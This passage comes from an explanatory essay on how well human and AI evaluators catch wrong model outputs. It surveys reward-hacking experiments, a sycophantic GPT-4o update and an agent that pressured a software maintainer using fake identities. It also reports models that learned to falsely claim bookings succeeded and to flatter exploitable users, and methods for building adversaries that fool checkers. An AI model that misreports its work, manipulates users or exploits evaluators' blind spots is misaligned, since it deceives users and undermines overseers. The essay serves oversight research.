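Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in far longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

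That is a large reversal, though it does not isolate the cause as clearly as Chandna and colleagues suggest. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. Yet in a control run, they reintroduced the missing-text problem while keeping the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the instructions must have been enough to remove it. Their test for reward hacking is also narrower than the original. Wen and colleagues were looking for approval that increases more than correctness, and a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance would fit that description.

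Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the original study's human evaluation, retrain with the task-specific reward, or rerun the programming task with repairs. One reason was that each repaired run took eight high-end processors about three days. They expect the task-specific version to have the same fault, because its reward model was also trained without the story.

The missing human evaluation matters most to anyone who has to trust a checker. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers are still wrong, and nobody knows how convincing those are. If evaluators accepted 70% of them, as they did with the trained policy's errors in the original study, about 20% of all outputs would be both wrong and accepted. Before training, with 51% of answers wrong and evaluators accepting 47% of those, the figure would have been about 24%. The rise in accuracy is therefore consistent with a model that has become more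 useful but whose remaining errors are harder to catch.

### The reply, and the programming result

The original authors defended the design, saying they had used flawed reward models on purpose because the study was meant to show what happens under flawed supervision. They said they had not prompted the policy to deceive, given it examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving people. Withholding the story from the reward model was meant to represent human judges who lack the time to check a long article, and earlier experiments on debate had also kept the text from the judge. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that while the leading laboratories may be able to afford long texts, many other companies cannot. They granted that people may reasonably disagree about the line between unintended and intended deception.

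The defence justifies hiding the story from the reward model better than it justifies hiding it from the policy. Rushed judges who skip the reading are a real problem, and the study's own evaluators had time for only a fifth of the passage. But weak supervision is a limit on the checker, so it gives no reason to hide the story from the policy too. With access to the story, the policy could have found the correct answer by reading. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier debate experiments had help that this reward model lacked, such as a tool that confirmed whether a quotation appeared in the text.

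The critics overstate their case when they write that Wen and colleagues' paper nowhere mentions the limited information. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them, so a careful reader could have noticed. But the main text doesn't discuss this, and the paper doesn't mention the shortened stories.

Correctness improved in the control run that rewarded true correctness, which also complicates the claim that the policy could not learn to be right. If that run used the same shortened stories, some improvement was possible, and the approval-based rewards failed to produce it.

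The programming result holds up better under re-examination. The experiment's code cut off 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. But the model saw most problems in full, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The false positive rate, measured with ten students, rose 18 points after training on an artificial rule that imitated the way people test programs. This supports the fairly specific claim that training on a few easy tests can produce wrong programs that also pass the easy tests people write for themselves. It is weaker evidence about training on human opinions, because no evaluator scored the programs used in training.

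### Learning from users instead of paid evaluators

Companies also collect ratings from the people who use their products. These ratings are free and come in huge numbers, but the rater has a personal stake in the conversation, and the model often has information about the rater.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They had other language models play users who talked with the safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained Llama on the highly and poorly rated conversations. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, advice on a risky choice, and political questions.

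Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model behaved well almost everywhere. The booking task comes closest to exploiting an evaluator's ignorance. The assistant tries to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Honest reports of the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had gone through. This is nearly the same as the case of the assistant that hides a failed installation from the log, except that here a language model learned to do it in conversation. In the other tasks, the policy learned to encourage harmful plans, leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice, and agree with extreme political opinions.

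Williams and colleagues built the weakness into their simulated users, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are. To test how much the result depends on their number, they made only 2% of users in the personal-problems task willing to reward harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from details in their background. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A tester who read fifty conversations drawn at random from such a population would have a 36% chance of seeing no exploitable users.

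Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were little better at detecting the harm. Scores often barely moved after training, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, they matched the original model's. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harm but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the safety data was working.

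The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking, such as by raising doubts about the trip. The filter changed which behaviour earned approval but did not make honesty the better strategy. Experiments that used models as evaluators have run into related problems.

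When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts of the case. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, as they acknowledge, so it is weak evidence of intent. But a reviewer who relied on the model's explanations would have found them reassuring.

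The same harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The experiments used simulated users, partly because repeatedly exposing real people to a model that might encourage their worst plans raises ethical problems. Some of the simulated settings are also contrived, and Williams and colleagues call their risky-choice task unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues think paid evaluators are harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about the person who will score its output. It cannot tailor flattery to that person or target their particular weaknesses. It can still exploit errors that evaluators as a group tend to make, such as testing programs only with numbers in ascending order. Paid evaluators who chat with the model before rating it lose some of this protection, because they reveal things about themselves in the conversation.

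Micah Carroll co-wrote both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues' work, so the critique comes from someone who takes the danger seriously. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that products trained on user ratings have already done so. But they doubt that the reading experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training with paid evaluators.

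### What happened to GPT-4o

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the closest thing to a field test. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at the time at about 500 million. OpenAI later gave an unusually frank account of how it came to release a flattering model.

OpenAI trains on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It believes that the update's changes, including a new signal from users' ratings, together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This suggests that the balance between signals matters more than whether user ratings are among them. OpenAI still calls these ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

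OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but none of the required pre-launch checks measured it. Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, as some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday, and changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap. It later committed to blocking future launches over behaviour problems, including when testers' impressions suggest a problem but user statistics look good.

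Unlike the simulation, the episode involved real users and commercial stakes, but it is weaker evidence of cause because OpenAI has not reported what happens when it removes only the user ratings. Nobody measured how often users accepted false statements either, so we can't calculate a false positive rate. The episode is good evidence that a model can win users' approval while getting worse by its developer's own standards. It provides little evidence about paid evaluators, because OpenAI did not say where its primary signal came from.

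### What the record supports

The evidence on user ratings is strong enough to act on. The simulations show that models can learn through training to identify and exploit a small minority of vulnerable users, and a major developer partly blames user ratings for a failure in its own product. Anyone who trains on thumbs-up data should assume that it rewards some harmful answers and check for them with a method that doesn't rely on asking users.

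Training on approval has plausibly made models better at misleading paid evaluators, but the size of the effect is unknown. The 24-point rise on reading questions comes from a policy that mostly had not seen enough of the story to answer, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for other systems. The 18-point rise in programming is more reliable but is based on ten people. The repaired experiment isn't grounds for reassurance either, because no human evaluator judged its outputs. An informative next experiment would use the full stories and human evaluators, and would compare the model's false positive rates before and after training, using only questions that both versions get wrong.

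In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. The incident does not show that training on approval taught the model to mislead, because the agent was pursuing the task it had been set, and the maintainer's approval was an obstacle to that task rather than a training reward.

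The dispute over the reading experiment also suggests checking two things before training on approval: whether the policy can reach the right answer with the information and ability it has, and whether the person or model scoring the answer can tell that it is right. In the flawed experiment, both checks would mostly have failed because of choices in the code. A developer can fix that kind of fault by supplying the missing text. But both checks can also fail when everybody has the full text, if the problem is too hard for the policy to solve reliably and for the evaluator to check in the time allowed. There is no bug to fix in that case, so the developer has to find out how many wrong answers the evaluators accept.

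## Measuring evaluators' errors before anyone tries to fool them

The easiest way to find out how many wrong answers evaluators accept is to have them judge outputs the model produced in normal use, with the time, pay and tools they will have on the job, and compare their verdicts with ground truth. Evaluators will probably accept more wrong answers when the outputs are chosen to mislead them, but testers need this baseline to measure how much harm an adversary adds. If evaluators already fail on ordinary outputs, the evaluation process needs to be fixed before adversarial testing begins.

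### Why accuracy is the wrong number

Suppose a policy is right 75% of the time and three evaluators each judge the same 100 outputs.

| Evaluator | Wrong outputs accepted, of 25 | Right outputs rejected, of 75 | Accuracy | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 25 | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| Moderate | 10 | 15 | 75% | 14% |
| Strict | 0 | 25 | 75% | 0% |

The trusting evaluator catches no errors because it accepts every output, yet it has the same accuracy as the other two. If the policy improves until it is right 90% of the time, the trusting evaluator's accuracy also rises to 90%, even though it still catches no errors. An accuracy figure therefore means little until the tester compares it with the score an evaluator would get by accepting every output.

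Counting only the errors that evaluators catch has the opposite fault, because someone who rejects everything gets full marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people work with AI, recommends mixing in true but surprising statements, so that needless rejections cost something. It also borrows a measure from signal detection theory that separates the ability to tell right from wrong from a general readiness to reject:

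$d' = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{false positive rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false negative rate})$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. An evaluator who is guessing has a $d'$ of zero. The moderate evaluator, with a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 20%, has a $d'$ of about 1.1. Swapping the two rates leaves $d'$ unchanged. So telling evaluators to be stricter might halve the number of wrong outputs they accept without making them any better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. In training, accepting fewer wrong outputs could still be worth rejecting more correct ones.

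A suspicious evaluator will also reject some wrong outputs by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of language models as overseers, therefore keeps a separate count of rejections in which the evaluator correctly identifies the criterion the output violated.

Overall accuracy can also hide a real change in evaluators' behaviour. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked paid raters to fact-check sentences written by Gemini, some of them with help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, showing raters its evidence, reasoning and verdict made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. But when the fact-checker was right, raters with this help were right 86% of the time, against 71% without it. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. These gains and losses roughly cancelled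 out, so they showed up only when the results were split by whether the fact-checker was right.

### Where the right answers come from

To mark the evaluators' verdicts, a tester needs something the evaluators lack, such as expertise, a document, more time or hindsight.

Sandwiching is an experimental design based on differences in expertise. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a research programme. The model is more capable at the task than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get reliable health advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or medical literature. When they think they have succeeded, clinicians assess the result. The experts must not help before then,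 because that would make the non-experts' method look better than it is.

Sandwiching can measure how often non-experts go wrong only on questions that experts can settle. A much stronger model would eventually be working on questions that experts can't settle either. The hope is that a method that repeatedly succeeds without the experts' help will keep working where no experts exist.

Withholding a document, or the time to read it, takes fewer resources. Wen and colleagues limited reading time with the QuALITY stories. This method identifies errors caused by missing information, but not errors caused by an evaluator's lack of training to understand the document, which more reading time would not fix. The published estimate is that people without a time limit agree with the QuALITY answer key 93.5% of the time, so either the key contains errors or ambiguities or the readers make mistakes.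 A measured error rate of a few per cent on such a task could be mostly noise.

For programs, the tester can use tests hidden from the evaluator. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes them all may still fail on other cases. A failed test also may not show which line is at fault, or whether an evaluator who rejected the program had noticed the real problem.

Researchers can check forecasts against later outcomes. In one of the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), people predict how likely someone is to be rearrested, and police records eventually show whether that person was. But an arrest is not proof of a crime, and a single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 30% was sensible. Outcomes also arrive late, perhaps long after a model was rewarded for the forecast in training.

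The most detailed ground truth identifies the mistake itself. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mix of law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Most of the flawed solutions come with the location of the error, a description of it, or both. One programming subset has only right-or-wrong labels, so it can test whether an evaluator rejects a bad program but not whether they understand why it is bad.

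An evaluator who is good at telling that a solution is wrong may not be good at finding the error. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments, and human experts in 26%. Some of the failures may be due to ambiguity rather than lack of skill, since the experts often disagreed with one another.

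Annotations like these are expensive, and experts don't always produce a usable answer. They judged only 222 of 319 medical items and 120 of 192 Lojban items to be reliable enough for the tests. A single expert is also an unreliable reference point. One clinician found the annotated error in 34% of the flawed medical solutions, while the best model found it in 80%, although a panel of clinicians might have done much better.

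Many of the flaws are also artificial. Experts wrote some, and models inserted others on request. An evaluator who finds planted errors may miss the kinds that a policy makes by itself, so the tester still needs a sample of the policy's own output to get a baseline on ordinary work. The medical set comes fairly close, because all its errors are real model mistakes, but the researchers selected questions that were difficult for models.

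### What people with an assistant were doing

Bowman and colleagues also ran a small sandwiching experiment, using existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered either 100 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark or 100 QuALITY questions with five minutes for each. They could talk to an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, and they answered a separate sample of questions alone for comparison.

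| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

People did better with an unreliable assistant than either they or the assistant did alone. Bowman and colleagues called this encouraging but listed several reasons for caution. Only ten people took part, and the researchers dropped one from each task for doing too well alone to fit the sandwiching design. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which is impossible when the answer is unknown. Some of their confidence was misplaced, since their combined vote was wrong on 19% of the exam questions where it reached maximum confidence.

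The participants described sensible techniques, such as asking for individual facts before asking for an answer, or restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) checked the transcripts to see whether such questioning had helped. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in the rest. They did best when they sent none. A second run with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

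Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may often have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This could produce scores close to the actual ones without anyone detecting an error by the model. Someone who knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 60 from four options would score about 55 alone. If they copied the model on those 60, and it was right on 60% of them, they would score 76. The actual scores were 57% and 75%.

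The transcripts don't prove that this happened. People ask more about questions they find hard, so long conversations could be a symptom of difficulty rather than evidence that questioning is useless. On the reading task, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy. Participants there couldn't have known the answers beforehand, and they seem to have done more real checking, using the model to find quotations that they could verify in the story. On the exam questions, though, much of the improvement may have come from what people already knew, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

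### A test against plain deference

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could do better than defer to a model on subjects they knew little about. They used two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after talking freely with GPT-3.5. The model alone scored 75%. People who only talked to it scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had copied its answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both sides scored 73%.

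*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, also examines the 72 cases in which a participant was right although the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the correct answer this time, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several questions. People can catch errors this way, but a model that is consistently wrong would give them no contradictions to find. Reading arguments for both sides helped when the model was wrong, though this result came from an exploratory analysis and the overall benefit was not significant.

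The main experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to judge 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, participants gave a probability for each possible answer, then read an answer written by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and gave new probabilities. The researchers had told them that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave final probabilities. Half of them, the aided group, also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

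The aided group scored 73% and the control group 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, so a participant who accepted all its answers would have scored 75%. Neither group beat that score, despite about 16 hours of research per person. Compared with accepting every answer, a participant gains a point by rejecting a wrong answer and loses a point by rejecting a right one. The control group averaged about 35.5 correct answers, so its members must have rejected slightly more right answers than wrong ones on average.

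Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong and a checker was needed. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. Offering the second of two waves of participants a bonus of \$15 per correct answer did not eliminate the rise in confidence in wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Participants' explanations fit both. Several took the absence of contrary evidence as support for the model, and one leaned towards its answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

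That reasoning is sensible, because someone who can't settle a question but knows the model is usually right does best to follow it. Failing to find a contradiction is also weak evidence that none exists, so it's reasonable to become somewhat more confident, even when the answer is wrong. The experiment can't cleanly separate biased research from honest research that was too shallow. That distinction matters for choosing a remedy but not for measuring the checker's errors, because the checker accepts the wrong answer either way.

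Experts reviewed the research questions for the twelve answers that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. In the first wave, the aided group did slightly but significantly worse than the control group, 72% against 74%. The gap disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added the bonus.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to say much about the average, but the spread suggests that GPT-4's answers pulled strong and weak researchers towards the same score. If so, the answers probably also led them to make the same mistakes, which would make those errors systematic.

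Recchia and colleagues caution against generalizing too far, since they tested only simple protocols, on questions with two possible answers, with lay judges who may have varied in commitment. Experts might show less bias, and a full debate might do better than a list of research questions. The GPT-4 version is long out of date, and its twelve errors may not resemble those of current models. The results are therefore weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. But they do show that a checker given help and 20 minutes of research can still do no better than one approving every answer, so this is worth testing for.

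People don't defer to AI in every setting, either. Berger and colleagues pooled over 41,000 decisions from medical diagnosis, misinformation detection and other tasks, and found that people tended to stick to their first judgement. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.4. They accepted few wrong answers mainly because they rarely accepted any advice that contradicted them, so a test should measure whether a given group of evaluators is too trusting or too stubborn.

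### What to record

The number of different wrong outputs matters more than the number of evaluators. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the questions differed from one another about three times as much as the participants did, so a hundred more people judging the same twelve errors would have added little. A tester needs roughly 90 independent wrong outputs to estimate a false positive rate of around 40% to within ten percentage points. That means judging about 370 ordinary outputs if the policy is right 75% of the time and over 1,800 if it is right 95% of the time, so the baseline requires more judging as the policy improves.

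A measurement of evaluators' errors also goes out of date. Jain and colleagues found that their pool of unaided raters improved from 75% to 83% accuracy between the first and last rounds of their study, apparently through practice. Bringing in new raters could easily reverse such a gain.

For each kind of task, the tester should record:

- How many wrong outputs evaluators accepted, out of all the wrong ones, and whether those who rejected a wrong output identified the real fault.
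- How many right outputs they rejected. With few items, a perfect score makes $d'$ infinite, so the usual correction adds half an item to the count and one to the total. Catching five errors out of five then counts as 92%.
- How confident evaluators were before seeing the model's answer, after seeing it and after checking it, with separate averages for right and wrong answers.
- How much time and effort they spent on right and wrong outputs. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no significant difference in people's checking between the two when the model's answer carried no sign of uncertainty. With one kind of uncertainty display, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones.
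- What plain deference would have scored on the same outputs, and, where the budget allows, how a few evaluators did without seeing the model's answer.

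## Using a weaker system as the adversary

A baseline covers only the mistakes that a policy happens to make. Training on approval pushes a policy toward the mistakes that evaluators miss, and a developer would like to know which mistakes those will be before training starts. The stronger policy doesn't exist yet, so the tester substitutes a weaker person or model that is already available. The tester gives this substitute the goal of producing wrong outputs that the checker accepts, then uses ground truth to count how often the substitute succeeds.

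In the median exercise, the adversary would have to write a program that fails the full set of 34 tests but gets the reviewer's approval. If the program is correct, the attempt doesn't count. If it is wrong and the reviewer approves it, the tester records a false positive.

The reviewer should work under the same conditions as in the baseline measurement, with correct programs mixed in with the wrong ones. The mix affects the result, because evaluators who know that half the outputs are wrong will be on their guard. AISI points out that people auditing an AI system would mostly see work that is fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive for the rare failure. A test full of attacks can therefore make evaluators look better than they will be in real audits.

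### People in the AI's place

The approach goes back to 2019, when language models were too weak to argue a case at length. In an essay for OpenAI on why AI safety needs social scientists, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked whether people judge well enough for debate to work. To test this without waiting for better models, they proposed experiments in which two people play the AI debaters, one honest and one lying, before a human judge.

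Most of the conditions that Irving and Askell set for such an experiment apply to any test of a checker. The experimenters must know the right answer, and the wrong answer must be plausible, or the honest debater will win for uninteresting reasons. The liar must know more than the judge. The judge must be able to check something, because arguments can't help a judge decide the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw. The set-up should also hide "tells", such as a liar's tone of voice or hesitation, which an AI might not have.

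Irving and Askell tried debate informally with human players, using a picture of a cat or a dog that only the debaters could see. The debaters argued over what it showed, drew boxes on a blank version for the judge, and could each reveal one pixel at the end. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result. A judge could catch a human liar by asking both players to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds, but an AI might be able to invent details that fast.

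Irving and Askell worried mainly that an experiment would show a method working when it does not. Experts in a subject have mostly practised telling the truth about it, so they may lie badly, which makes the judge look better than they are. An experiment with randomly chosen debaters could find that honest debaters win, even though practised liars would have beaten them. Irving and Askell therefore suggested training debaters by having them practise against each other, and keeping those who win most. They also thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one.

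Some early human debaters found weaknesses. According to AISI, dishonest debaters in later OpenAI studies won by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to locate. In 2023, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a more general approach, in which developers test an oversight process with behaviour they already know is bad.

### Debaters against GPT-4

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put much of the 2019 plan into practice in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, who took turns as judges and advisers. The judge had to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question without reading the story. The advisers had the story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. In consultancy, a single adviser defended a randomly chosen answer, which was wrong about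 half the time. In debate, the judge saw the two debaters' latest statements only after both were in, because debaters defending the wrong answer tended to take longer to write.

The researchers also ran both arrangements with GPT-4 as the adviser.

| Adviser | Arrangement | Sessions | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| Person | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
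| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

With human advisers, debate was significantly better than consultancy (p = 0.04), but with GPT-4 there was no detectable difference. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4, so the GPT-4 result doesn't show that consultancy is safe. A tester who used GPT-4 as the only adversary would have reported about a third of the false positive rate that students from a debate team could produce.

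The two rates come from small samples, roughly 48 and 38 sessions if half of the advisers were lying. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added GPT-4 partway through the study. But the transcripts suggest why GPT-4 did badly. In consultancy, about 26% of the material it quoted repeated passages it had already used, compared with 2% for people. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 was lying (87%) than when it was telling the truth (74%). Michael and colleagues think that its clumsy lies were easy to detect, whereas it could not fully remove judges' doubts when it was honest.

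The human liars succeeded mostly by omission. In human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the adviser in 52% of the mistaken verdicts. An opponent in a debate can supply that evidence, though the honest side had overlooked something it could have used in 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts.

Even the human result may understate the danger. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed better dishonest strategies or given up too easily. They could not tell from the transcripts, because that would require inventing a better lie and guessing whether the judge would have believed it.

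### More drafts, better lies

A tester without a debate team can strengthen a model by having it write several arguments and submitting only the most convincing one. This is best-of-n selection with persuasiveness as the score. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this method with the same kind of story questions. At each turn, the adviser model wrote up to 32 arguments, and a second model, which couldn't see the story either, selected the one it rated most persuasive.

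With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, more drafts made consultants more persuasive, but the gain was larger for those defending wrong answers, so the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room for improvement when arguing for wrong ones. In debate, the judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive.

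The judge in these experiments believed consultants about 90% of the time, according to Julian Michael in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If half of the advice is wrong, a judge this trusting must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers and can be right at most 60% of the time. The decline in consultancy is therefore weak evidence about how a more careful judge would do. The rise in debate is better supported, because a follow-up study with a better-calibrated model judge found it again.

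People did considerably better than the model. In the main human test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, and were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The 22% averages over honest and dishonest consultants. Judges had most trouble with the dishonest ones, so their false positive rate was higher than that, possibly close to 44%. Again, the main problem was that judges failed to extract evidence the consultant was withholding, which contributed to 74% of the errors in consultancy.

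All advisers in that test chose from 16 drafts, so it doesn't show how people's errors grow with the number of drafts. A cruder comparison comes from another 519 verdicts with weaker advisers, Claude 2.1 choosing from four drafts and GPT-3.5 choosing from 16. Both were much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo as consultants. They also did about equally well against people, although model judges had ranked Claude far above GPT-3.5, so people and models evidently find different things persuasive.

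Developing the adversary against a model judge can save money, but the judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can stand in for people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), ordinary model judges were about as accurate after debates as people were, at roughly 70%, but different lies can fool two judges with the same accuracy. A model judge can help to pick promising attacks, but the final count of successful attacks has to come from the checker that the developer intends to use.

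### Choosing and equipping the adversary

In 2023, people were clearly better liars than GPT-4. Current models are far more capable, so this advantage may have shrunk or disappeared, but people can still try ideas that a model trained to be helpful would not. However, people are slow, expensive and hard to schedule. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI persuaders in live conversations, and reassigned participants to an AI if no human partner turned up within three minutes. Of the 141 participants with an AI persuader, 66 had been reassigned this way.

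A model can cheaply make many attempts to mislead an evaluator, including ones a person might be too embarrassed to try, but they may all be the same idea in different words. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human work. A sensible compromise is to have people look for new kinds of error and a model produce many examples of each. The tester should still report the success rates of the human and model attempts separately.

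Prompting is the easiest way to make a model act as an adversary, but Khan and colleagues found that models prompted to defend a wrong answer often conceded the point. A small change to the wording of one prompt made them concede on a further 3% of questions. On other datasets, where wrong answers were harder to defend, rewriting the prompts did not stop the concessions. This failure is easy to overlook. If the adversary always concedes, the judge scores 100%, but the test hasn't measured whether the judge can be misled. Selecting from several drafts requires no training, and it made the models more persuasive than showing them examples of winning arguments did.

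Training the adversary comes closest to the process the developer is worried about, but it needs far more verdicts than people can give. The tester therefore has to train against an automatic imitation of the checker, like the rule Wen and colleagues used for programs. The adversary then learns to exploit the imitation's errors, some of which people won't make.

Telling the adversary the right answer partly makes up for its lack of ability. It then only has to find a convincing way to get the problem wrong, and it knows which evidence to avoid. For the median exercise, the tester could give it a correct program and the full test set. A policy in training often wouldn't have this help, so a checker that holds up against a well-informed adversary has passed a harder test in that respect. But a model that knows it is defending a falsehood may concede. Khan and colleagues recommend giving both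 sides the same instructions and never telling a model that its answer is wrong. The adversary can still read the story the question is about and work out for itself what to leave out.

An adversary should usually see the verdicts too, since a policy in training learns from its scores. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares such a policy to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write answers that get high marks, even when the student knows they are flawed. An adversary without feedback couldn't learn which flawed answers get high marks. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, advisers could see the judge's current probabilities after each round and adjust their case.

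But feedback makes the results harder to interpret. An adversary that has found one careless evaluator may direct all its attempts at that person. It is safer to let it practise on one set of evaluators and questions, then measure the false positive rate on new ones.

The tester should record how many attempts the adversary makes. An adversary that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer through in 20 tries, so a report that it "fooled the reviewer" may describe a success rate of only 5%. The tester should also count the drafts that the adversary discarded before anyone judged them. With 16 drafts each, 200 submitted answers represent 3,200 attempts at finding a weakness, yet evaluators still judge only 200. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the gain from extra drafts levelled off beyond 16, but they also made the model's sampling more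 random at 32 drafts, which may have weakened its arguments.

The tester should write down the pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that the successful attacks were unrealistic or that 35% is acceptable. The tester should also record in advance the evaluators, the number of attempts, the rule for deciding that an answer is wrong, and how strong the adversary must be for a pass to count. That last requirement is tempting to drop after a good result.

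### A worked comparison

As a hypothetical example, suppose evaluators judge 400 wrong answers mixed with correct ones. Half of the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes by the current model, and half come from an adversary trying to get them accepted.

| Source of the wrong answers | Accepted | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 30 of 200 | 15% | 11% to 21% |
| Adversary | 70 of 200 | 35% | 29% to 42% |

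The difference is 20 percentage points, with an interval of about 12 to 28, so chance is a poor explanation. If passing required the whole interval in each condition to lie below 25%, the checker would pass on ordinary mistakes and clearly fail against the adversary.

How much this matters depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct answers. If the policy is right 75% of the time, making its errors as convincing as the adversary's raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 5% to 11%. On harder questions, where the policy is right only 10% of the time, the share rises from 60% to 78%. The checker is unfit for those questions even without an attack, because most of the answers it accepts are already wrong.

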